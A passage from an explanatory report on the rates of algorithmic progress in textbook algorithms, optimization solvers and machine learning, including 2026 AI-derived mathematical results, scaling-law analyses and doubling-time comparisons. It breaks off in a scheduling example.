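| Growth | Steps for n = 1,000 | Steps for n = 1,000,000 |
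|---|---|---|
| n log n | 10,000 | 20 million |
| n² | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| n³ | 1 billion | 10^18 |
| 2^n | about 10^301 | about 10^301,030 |

Replacing an n² sorting algorithm with an n log n one gives a 100-fold speedup for a thousand names and a 50,000-fold speedup for a million. At a billion steps per second, sorting the million names takes 17 minutes with the slower algorithm and 0.02 seconds with the faster one.

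The first three rows are polynomial (growing no faster than n raised to some fixed power), while the last is exponential. MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve?* compares exponential problems to guessing the combination of a lock. One dial with ten digits has 10 settings, four dials have 10,000, and fifty have 10^50. As with the logic solvers, faster hardware helps little with such growth. A machine a thousand times faster lets a 2^n method handle only about ten more items, while an n² method can handle 32 times as many.

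### The record of 113 families

Sherry and Thompson chose their problems from 57 textbooks, using one per decade since the 1960s for each of 11 areas of computer science when a textbook was available. Using more than 1,137 research papers, they traced the history of 113 algorithm families, averaging eight algorithms each. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case asymptotic complexity. Families averaged just 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm.

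One of these families solves the maximum subarray problem. Suppose a shop's daily results over six days are 3, −5, 4, −1, 6 and −2, and the owner wants to find the run of consecutive days with the highest total. The first published method, from 1977, adds up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps for n days. Within two years, researchers had found methods that take n² and n log n steps.

In 1982, Jay Kadane found an algorithm that reads the list only once. For each day, it records the best total of any run ending on that day. That run either extends the previous day's best run or starts that day, so the totals are 3, −2, 4, 3, 9 and 7. The largest is 9, for the run from the third day to the fifth.

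Sherry and Thompson convert each family's speedup into a yearly rate, which can make a few early jumps look like steady progress. For a million days, going from n³ to n is a speedup of 10^12, or about 93% a year over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019. But the whole gain came in the first five years, and running time can't grow more slowly than n because every method has to read all the numbers.

Across the whole collection, the results depend heavily on the size of the problem:

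| | n = 1 thousand | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain of the median family | 6% | 15% | 28% |
| Families that improved faster than hardware | 18% | 30% | 43% |

The hardware figure is the average yearly growth in processor speed from 1978 to 2017. The median algorithm family improved faster than that only on problems with more than about a trillion items.

The medians describe few families well, because the rates form two large clusters. Just under half of the families show little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, meaning they became more than eleven times faster each year. A general rate of 15% a year would be far too high for the first group and far too low for the second.

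### How a problem becomes tractable

Most of the families with the highest rates went from exponential to polynomial growth. About 31% of all families started with an algorithm whose growth was exponential or faster, often one that tried every possibility.

Matrix chain multiplication is an example. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying several in a row gives the same result however the calculation is grouped, though some groupings take far more work. Twenty matrices can be grouped in about 1.77 billion ways, but all of these are built from the same 210 stretches of neighboring matrices. A program can find the grouping that takes the least work for each short stretch, store it, and reuse it for longer ones, which takes only 1,330 comparisons. For 100 matrices, it takes 166,650 comparisons, while the number of groupings is about 2 × 10^56.

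This technique of solving each shared part once is called dynamic programming. In 1971, Donald Knuth applied it to another problem that had taken exponential time, arranging a search tree to make lookups as fast as possible, and solved it in n³ steps. T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced that to n log n the same year.

Such huge speedups partly reflect how slow the first published algorithm was. If it was a brute-force search that nobody would have run on a large problem, the measured gain is enormous, but no user experienced it as a speedup because they couldn't solve large problems at all before. An algorithm family can also make the jump from brute force only once.

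### Why half of the families barely moved

Sherry and Thompson suggest several reasons why a family might not improve. Researchers may have neglected it, it may already have the best possible algorithm, or it may still be intractable at the problem sizes in their study.

Sorting shows how computer scientists can prove that an algorithm is the best possible. A list of three names can be in any of six orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, which means some lists need a third comparison. The same argument shows that sorting a million names takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort never needs more than about 19 million, so its worst case can barely be improved.

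Such a proof is called a lower bound. It applies only to the problem it describes, and this one covers methods that sort by comparing pairs of names. Sorting whole numbers by their digits can be faster.

Liu and coauthors surveyed the known lower bounds for the same collection of families. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites their result as showing that 64% of algorithms already have the best possible asymptotic complexity. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at around half of the problems. On either figure, proven limits are common enough to account for much of the lack of progress.

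The intractable families appear not to improve partly because Sherry and Thompson count any move from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement. This makes sense for large problems. With a billion items, going from 2^(2n) steps to 2^n is a huge reduction, but the calculation is still too long to run. The rule ignores gains on small problems, though. With 20 items, the same change cuts the work about a millionfold and makes a slow calculation practically instant.

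Progress on textbook problems has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. The easy improvements may have run out, proven limits may have left less to find, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods. The data doesn't show which of these explanations hold. The answer matters for the self-improvement argument because a large workforce of AI researchers might restart progress on a neglected family but can't get past a proven limit.

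### What worst-case counts leave out

Asymptotic complexity ignores constant factors, so a new algorithm with better growth could still be slower at every practical problem size. To check whether constants matter, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of steps, constants included, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The speedups were nearly identical to those calculated without constants. The remaining families may be different, since complicated algorithms tend to have constants that are larger and harder to work out. For example, the most advanced methods for fast matrix multiplication have such large constants that nobody uses them.

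The worst case can also be very different from the cases people actually have. If a new solver is a thousand times faster on all but a few contrived instances, its worst-case complexity may not change. Mixed-integer and logic solvers work on problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their large practical gains came from methods such as presolve and clause learning, which exploit patterns in real instances, so worst-case growth rates reflect almost none of this progress.

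Linear programming algorithms can be either faster or slower in practice than theory suggests. Huiberts's talk *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* (2026) describes the simplex method as much faster than theory can explain. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method has a polynomial guarantee that the classic simplex method lacks, but it proved too slow for practical solvers.

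### Less memory or an approximate answer

Two follow-up studies looked at kinds of progress that the original one excluded. Both use a slightly extended list of 118 families.

Rome and colleagues studied how much working memory algorithms need in addition to their input and output. Nearly 80% of the families had not improved since their first algorithm. Many had little room to improve, as 84% now need memory that grows no faster than the input. Where algorithms did improve, they often did so faster than memory chips, whose access speed has improved by about 3% a year since 2000.

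Algorithms that save memory can also be slower. In 17% of the families, no single algorithm is best on both time and memory, and this share has been rising. A programmer who switches to the fastest algorithm may run out of memory on a large input, so a theoretical speedup isn't always available in practice.

Li and colleagues asked how much faster algorithms become if they can give slightly wrong answers. One example is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Finding the exact answer for one instance with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes, and its route is guaranteed to be at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

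Gains like this are rare. Approximation significantly lowered the asymptotic complexity of only about a fifth of the families. When Li and colleagues calculated yearly speedups for particular problem sizes and error tolerances, 85 to 90% of the families did not noticeably speed up. Allowing larger errors or larger inputs hardly changed this. But a few families sped up by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because approximation reduced their complexity from exponential to polynomial. Between a quarter and a third of the intractable problems can be approximated in polynomial time.

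Li and colleagues see their result as a reason to doubt that neural networks, which also produce approximate answers, can learn reliable approximations to most problems. That doubt is justified only if "reliable" means guaranteed for every input. The study counts algorithms with proven error limits, but a method without a proven limit may still work well on the inputs people care about, as the solvers do.

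### Can AI reopen stalled problems?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems made progress on several textbook problems that people had worked on for decades. Matrix multiplication is among the most important because it makes up much of the computation in neural networks.

The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. If each matrix is divided into four blocks, the standard method takes eight block multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The same method can be used for each block multiplication, so for matrices with 1,024 rows, applying it through ten rounds of halving cuts the number of multiplications from 8^10 (about 1.07 billion) to 7^10 (about 282 million). In general, the number of multiplications grows as about n^2.81 instead of n³.

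Researchers spent the next half century lowering this exponent. According to Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, it had reached 2.371339 by 2025, and a further improvement brought it to 2.371177. Progress had almost stopped before AI produced the next results. Within about two weeks, OpenAI released proofs that the exponent is below 2.258 and that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that in November OpenAI proved that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4, although many researchers had expected the true value to be 2.

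This has had no practical effect so far. Even ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would reduce the work only 2.3-fold for matrices with a thousand rows and 5.3-fold for those with a million. OpenAI's original proof established the exponent but didn't give an explicit algorithm. Pass constructed one, but calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

OpenAI's algorithm for linear programming, also released in November, is strongly polynomial, meaning that the limit on its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Under earlier polynomial guarantees, the limit could also grow with the number of digits in the input. If the workshop from the solver example changed the profit on a table from $500 to $499.87, that limit would rise, even though the problem would still have two products and two resources. According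 to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm was one of the two big open problems in optimization.

This matters less in practice than it may seem, because commercial solvers generally store each number in a fixed 64 bits. Extra digits therefore don't make their problems slower to solve.

The other big problem was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method's route from corner to corner of the set of allowed plans. It says that a reasonably short path connects any two corners, meaning one whose length grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Kalai organized an online collaboration in 2010 to settle the conjecture, and *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI has now disproved it.

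So a simplex method that visits only exact corners can't be polynomial in the worst case. But Huiberts notes that the smallest counterexample from the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that real simplex programs don't visit only exact corners. For example, they shift the problem's limits slightly, and Huiberts and coauthors had already shown that a version with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

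The gap between theory and practice is widest in logic solving. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed constant above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026 by finding algorithms whose running time grows more slowly. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler disproof followed a month later.

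Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries all the possibilities unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Under Sherry and Thompson's scoring rule, this landmark result would count as no effective improvement.

It did remove some apparent limits on other problems. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive lower bounds they could not prove without it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the example of finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network, which must take exponential time if the hypothesis is true. Disproving the hypothesis doesn't automatically provide a faster algorithm for each such problem, but it removes the reason for thinking none exists. The limit on comparison sorting is unaffected, because its proof doesn't depend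 on any conjecture.

AI has also restarted progress in other textbook families. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists new algorithms for multiplying whole numbers, for the Fourier transform used in signal processing, and for subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The subset sum algorithm is a theoretical advance, but its gain is small at practical sizes. The classic method takes about 2^(0.5n) steps and the new one about 2^(0.49n). For 100 numbers, this halves the work at best, and a larger constant factor could easily cancel the gain.

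The same catalog includes results that rule out progress. One concerns the vertex cover problem, which is to choose as few points in a network as possible so that every link touches at least one of them. It proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed factor below two of the smallest possible, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A simple method already achieves a factor of two, which leaves little room for a better guarantee.

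None of these results includes a measured speedup on a practical problem. The SAT solvers that AI agents wrote do solve real instances faster, but without improving the worst case.

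## Machine learning: fast measured gains that depend on scale

Researchers have to measure algorithmic progress in machine learning by training models and counting the operations, because no one can work out on paper how many steps a neural network will need to learn to recognize a dog or continue a sentence. The rates of improvement they estimate are among the fastest for any field, but newer experiments suggest that much of the gain appears only in very large models.

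### Loss and scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It gives each possible token a probability, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that follows. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in this process. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

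The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For one token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over a text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 2 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 1 in 200 has a loss of 5.3. Even an ideal model would have some loss, because text isn't fully predictable. Researchers subtract this irreducible loss and study the rest, the reducible loss.

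A scaling law describes how loss falls as models grow. If developers choose the size of the model and the amount of text well, the law is roughly

reducible loss = A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and A and α depend on the method and the data. On a chart where each step along an axis multiplies compute or loss by a fixed factor, this is a straight line, and a larger α makes it steeper. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute under one widely used scaling law.

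They also give a simple account of how loss affects success at a task. If an answer is T tokens long and the reducible loss is L per token, the chance of getting the whole answer right is about e^(−LT). With a loss of 0.01, a model gets a 10-token answer right 90% of the time and a 100-token answer 37% of the time. Halving the loss raises the first figure to 95% and the second to 61%. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which real tokens aren't, but it gives one reason why the same improvement in training can look small on one test and large on another.

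### Reading a gain off two curves

To compare an old training method with a new one, researchers can train a series of models with each, plot loss against compute, and compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 300 units and the new one needs 100, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3.

If the two curves are parallel lines, the gain is 3 everywhere, and a single number describes the improvement. If the new line is steeper, the gain depends on where we draw the horizontal line. For example, let the reducible loss be 4 × C^(−1/5) with the old method and 4 × C^(−1/4) with the new one. Halving the loss then takes 32 times as much compute with the old method but only 16 times as much with the new one:

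| Reducible loss | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8 |

With less than one unit of compute, the old method is better, so a developer who tested both methods only on tiny models would reject the new one.

### Image recognition and language, 2012 to 2023

The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured in image recognition means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. Over the same period, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in chip-making, would have become 11 times more efficient. The algorithmic gain was 44-fold because the best network of 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. The earlier GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet,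 but each one took 2.6 times as many operations, so the gain was only 4.3-fold.

Machine translation improved faster than image recognition. A transformer matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks on which researchers had spent a lot of effort and made obvious progress. They thought the techniques behind the image-recognition gains were fairly general but might help much less with certain reasoning tasks.

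In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated progress from records of 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year, so that each year of progress has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in model size and the amount of training text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

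Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, which later writers often quote for the whole period from 2012. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large, because that would have required training a model with 2014 methods on an enormous amount of compute. They also concluded that algorithms explained only 5 to 40% of the improvement in performance, because physical compute had grown about a million-fold.

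Their formula assumes parallel lines, but versions in which the slopes changed over time predicted the results of models left out of the fit almost as well. They therefore couldn't tell from the historical record whether new methods mainly shift the line or make it steeper.

The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally good, though some have better methods than others. According to Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could distort the estimate in either direction and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

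Ho's best guess is still higher than the 2024 estimate, at about tenfold a year including improvements made after the main training run. The 80% interval is 2- to 50-fold. Ho also finds such rates hard to explain. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet their designs don't look that different.

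### Taking a transformer apart

Controlled experiments can test where the gain came from. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Newer component | What it does | Gain |
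|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Keeps intermediate values in a suitable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of basic gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Transforms values inside the network | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of training steps over time | under 1.05 |

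The changes Gundlach and colleagues tested together give less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and multiplying the individual results overstates even that. When they restored four older components at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one, whereas multiplying the separate results gave 3.55. For the gain over an LSTM, the main type of language network before the transformer, multiplying gave 21.7-fold and the full comparison gave 7.9-fold.

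They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work even worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so a test that replaces only the engine would overstate the modern engine's advantage.

Some changes are hard to test in such small models. Published estimates of their gains are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only some of their parameters for each token), about 3-fold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76-fold, almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

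### An advantage that grows with compute

Much of the difference may come from the transformer's steeper scaling line. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can connect any token directly to earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The scaling exponent, which sets the slope of the line, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a version with 2017-style components, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

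With these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes roughly 1,700 times as much compute for the modern transformer and 31,000 times as much for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows about 18-fold with each halving. (The 1,700 and 31,000 figures are far above 90 because the exponent also depends on the text and on how it is divided into tokens.) The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. By extending the lines, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute.

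The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and coauthors recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With 100 times as much compute, a developer who followed their advice would make the model about 29 times as large and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and coauthors, who trained a model named Chinchilla, found that both should grow about tenfold. The earlier advice wasted little compute at the small scales where Kaplan's team had tested it, but it wastes more in larger training runs.

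Extending these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

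The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

At 10^16 operations, the total gain would be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that a decade of Moore's law would bring. Hardware may therefore have improved more than algorithms for tiny models, but algorithms have improved far more than hardware for large ones.

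### Progress compared with what?

A steeper line also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which method is the baseline. Suppose a company uses the new method from the earlier two-line example every year and multiplies its compute by 16 annually. Its gain over the old method doubles each year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, but it makes no gain over the new method because it is still using that method.

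Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at the historical rate. Algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% when measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. The two kinds of transformer have about equally steep scaling lines, so the mixture-of-experts models keep a constant twofold advantage as compute grows.

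Both rates are correct, but the 63% comes entirely from using more compute with an existing method, so it would disappear in a self-improvement loop that ran on fixed hardware. To measure how quickly researchers are finding better methods, a forecaster would have to compare each new method with the best previous one at the same scale.

### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The largest training runs in these experiments used roughly 10^17 operations, so reaching 2023 levels meant extending the lines about 100,000-fold. Over that distance, small errors in slope greatly change the estimate. If the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold, even with the curves pinned to the measured loss at 10^16 operations. The estimate of 22,000 lies within that range. The two scale-dependent changes accounted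 for most of the gain in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published very little on scaling up LSTMs. With better settings, an LSTM might have a steeper line. Something similar happened with basic gradient descent, which long seemed much worse than newer optimizers for training transformers until later work found settings that nearly closed the gap. But an earlier study of speech models also found a steeper line for transformers than for LSTMs.

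Ho considers the result important but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one study. Scale dependence also doesn't easily explain why models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their study leaves out reasoning training and other improvements made after the main training run.

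### Better data

Training texts can't be compared fairly by a model's loss on them, because some texts are easier to predict. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, therefore used scores on ten fairly easy question sets. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models with combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain, while better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

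The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web and used a trained program to select pages likely to improve a model. Replacing both the 2019 recipe and the 2019 text with their 2025 versions improved efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or by a factor of 1.57 a year. The separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold if they were independent, so here too they overlap.

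More varied data didn't always help on these questions. The Pile, a collection that added scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than the Reddit-based collection. Patel and Han suggest such material helps little with questions about ordinary English web text. They expect that tests of programming or problem-solving would have favored very different data.

The balance may also be different in large models. Carefully chosen text helps a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model has room for almost any useful text, and strict filtering may leave so little that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A small experiment can't measure that benefit. Most of the collections were selected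 from the same archive of web pages, which limits how much further filtering can go.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had reached a similar conclusion about data, but saw signs that algorithms were beginning to contribute more, including new network designs and a new optimizer. Some advances are hard to assign to either data or algorithms. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it only works if the model sometimes succeeds. It began to work well for language models partly because earlier training on text had made them good enough to do so.

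A developer can also produce training data with a larger model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the output of a large one, called the teacher. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it does not raise the highest level.

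This distinction matters for estimates of how quickly models trained with less compute catch up. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gets its headline figure by tracking the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute. Distillation may partly explain why such rates are so high. Ho doubts that it explains everything, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

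### Reasoning training

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model with extensive training in working through a problem before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the intermediate steps the model writes out. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) measures the gain by fitting a curve that relates training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models. The curve gives an estimate of how much training compute GPT-4o, probably o1's starting point, would have needed to match o1.

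On a test of PhD-level science questions, reasoning training improved results about as much as a ninefold increase in compute would have. Estimates for other models and for mathematics tests ranged from no gain to about 100-fold, with a central value of around tenfold. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute. The data were sparse, and Ho and Berg had to guess which earlier model some of the reasoning models were built from.

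Part of the gain comes from using more compute for every answer. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning and found that the training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally to the gain. Even without extended reasoning, the model wrote two to three times as much per answer as its predecessor, and extended reasoning increased this another 10- to 20-fold.

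The gain varied by task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest reasoning allowance, it was four times larger on a mathematics contest than on the science questions. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests they examined, and gains were barely visible in creative fiction and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics may have benefited more because its answers are easy to check, but that explanation is incomplete because models also improved on a test of open-ended, creative answers.

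Progress on broad measures has been faster since reasoning models appeared. The best score on Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures on which progress sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics.

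### The price of a fixed level of performance

The price of using a model reflects improvements that training compute doesn't measure, such as cheaper ways to run it. The 9-fold to 900-fold yearly price declines mentioned earlier come from Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* and cover 2023 to 2025. Over that period, the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

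Better hardware explains only a small part of this. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the AI chip performance a dollar buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the 40-fold yearly price decline by 1.49 still leaves a 27-fold decline. Not all of the remainder is algorithmic progress, because companies can also cut their profit margins or sell at a loss to win customers.

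These rates describe the price per token, but users care about the price of a finished answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning wrote about 20 to 60 times as much per answer as its predecessor. If the price per token fell 40-fold while each answer became 40 times longer, the user would save nothing. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the cost of running whole tests, and found that the price of a given score fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. They also found that much of the recent improvement in top scores depended on using more expensive models. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the overall price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

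Longer reasoning also adds a cost to every answer, whereas a better training method saves compute once, when a company trains the model. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes progress through reasoning more expensive to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that the cost recurs but argues that it may not stay high for long, because the price of reaching any given level of ability has been falling quickly.

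## Do gains carry over from one kind of problem to another?

Measured gains look much larger in machine learning than in solvers or textbook algorithms, but researchers have reported the gains over different periods and in different forms. Converting each gain into a doubling time, the number of years the speedup takes to double, makes them comparable. It also gives a first hint of whether progress spreads, because if gains carried over freely between fields, the fields should have improved at similar rates.

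### Doubling times compared

Mixed-integer solvers became 50 times faster over 19 years, which is about 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.4 years. Linear programming solvers became nine times faster over the same period, which is about 3.2 doublings, or one every 6 years.

The doubling time in years is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the factor by which speed grows each year. A gain of 15% a year doubles speed in about 5 years (0.693 / 0.140). Logic solvers needed 19% less time each year, so they became 1.23 times as fast each year (1 / 0.81) and doubled in speed every 3.3 years.

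| Field | Measured gain | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook algorithms, median family, 1 thousand items | 6% a year | 11.9 |
| Linear programming solvers, 2001–2020 | 9-fold in 19 years | 6.0 |
| Textbook algorithms, median family, 1 million items | 15% a year | 5.0 |
| Chess programs, at the playing strength of 1995 | 50-fold in about 20 years | 3.5 |
| Mixed-integer solvers, 2001–2020 | 50-fold in 19 years | 3.4 |
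| Logic solvers in contests, 2007–2011 | 19% less time a year | 3.3 |
| Textbook algorithms, median family, 1 billion items | 28% a year | 2.8 |
| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 32-fold in 8 years | 1.6 |
| Small language models, better data and recipes, 2019–2025 | 15-fold in 6 years | 1.5 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44-fold in 7 years | 1.3 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | compute halved every 8.4 months | 0.7 |
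| Machine translation, over three years | 61-fold in 3 years | 0.5 |
| Recent AI models, across benchmarks | 6-fold a year | 0.4 |

For comparison, compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Genewein and colleagues cite the sixfold yearly gain in the last row as an estimate for modern AI models. In their review of earlier studies, Ho and colleagues write that algorithmic progress often amounts to a doubling every one to two years. Only three of the 13 rows fall within that range.

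The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of optimization solver, because the same researchers timed both on the same machine under the same rules. Most other pairs of rows differ in more than the field. The textbook rows are based on theoretical worst-case step counts, and their medians fall between a large group of families that hardly improved and a small group that improved enormously. The solver rows leave out every instance that the old programs couldn't finish, so the true doubling times are probably shorter. The translation row compares just two systems, on a task chosen partly because progress had been obvious.

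The measured rate of improvement can depend as much on problem size and measurement method as on the field. The same textbook algorithm families double in performance in 12 years or in less than 3, depending on the number of items. For image recognition, retraining the old and new networks gave a doubling time of about 16 months, while Ho and colleagues cite a second estimate of nine months from a statistical model of published results.

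Some well-known doubling times don't belong in the table at all, because they describe something other than the compute needed for a fixed result:

| Trend | Time to double | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solvers, successive versions multiplied together | 13 months | steps timed on different sets of models |
| Programs that learn video games and simulated physics tasks | 5 to 18 months | practice needed, not compute |
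| Price of AI, falling 13-fold a year | 3 months | hardware, profit margins and algorithms together |
| Length of task that AI can complete | 4 months | what AI can do, with compute also growing |

Even with generous allowance for these differences, the rates are far apart. Standard linear programming algorithms hardly improved in the years after 2004, while image recognition and translation improved rapidly in the following decade. Any gains that spread between these fields were too small to make their rates similar. Similar rates wouldn't have proved that gains spread, either, since two fields can improve equally fast for unrelated reasons. A better test is to look at how a gain could carry over from one problem to another.

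### Shared components

Many programs rely on the same basic operations. Much of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and optimization solvers repeatedly solve systems of linear equations. A faster routine for such an operation speeds up every program that calls it, without anyone having to study those programs.

How much a program gains from a faster operation depends on how much of its running time that operation takes. Suppose two programs each run for 100 seconds, and matrix multiplication takes 80 seconds in the first and 10 in the second. If the multiplication becomes ten times faster, the first program finishes in 28 seconds, a 3.6-fold speedup, and the second in 91 seconds, a 1.1-fold speedup.

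The component must also return its result in a form the larger program can use. This is one reason mixed-integer solvers have gained little from the new linear programming methods for graphics processors, which usually return approximate answers.

### Translation into another problem

A gain can also spread when people restate their problem as one that already has a good solver. Suppose a school has to put three exams, in art, biology and chemistry, into a morning and an afternoon slot, and at least one student takes both art and biology. For each exam, a logic solver needs one yes-or-no variable: whether it takes place in the morning. Two clauses keep art and biology apart:

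1. Art is in the morning, or biology is in the morning.
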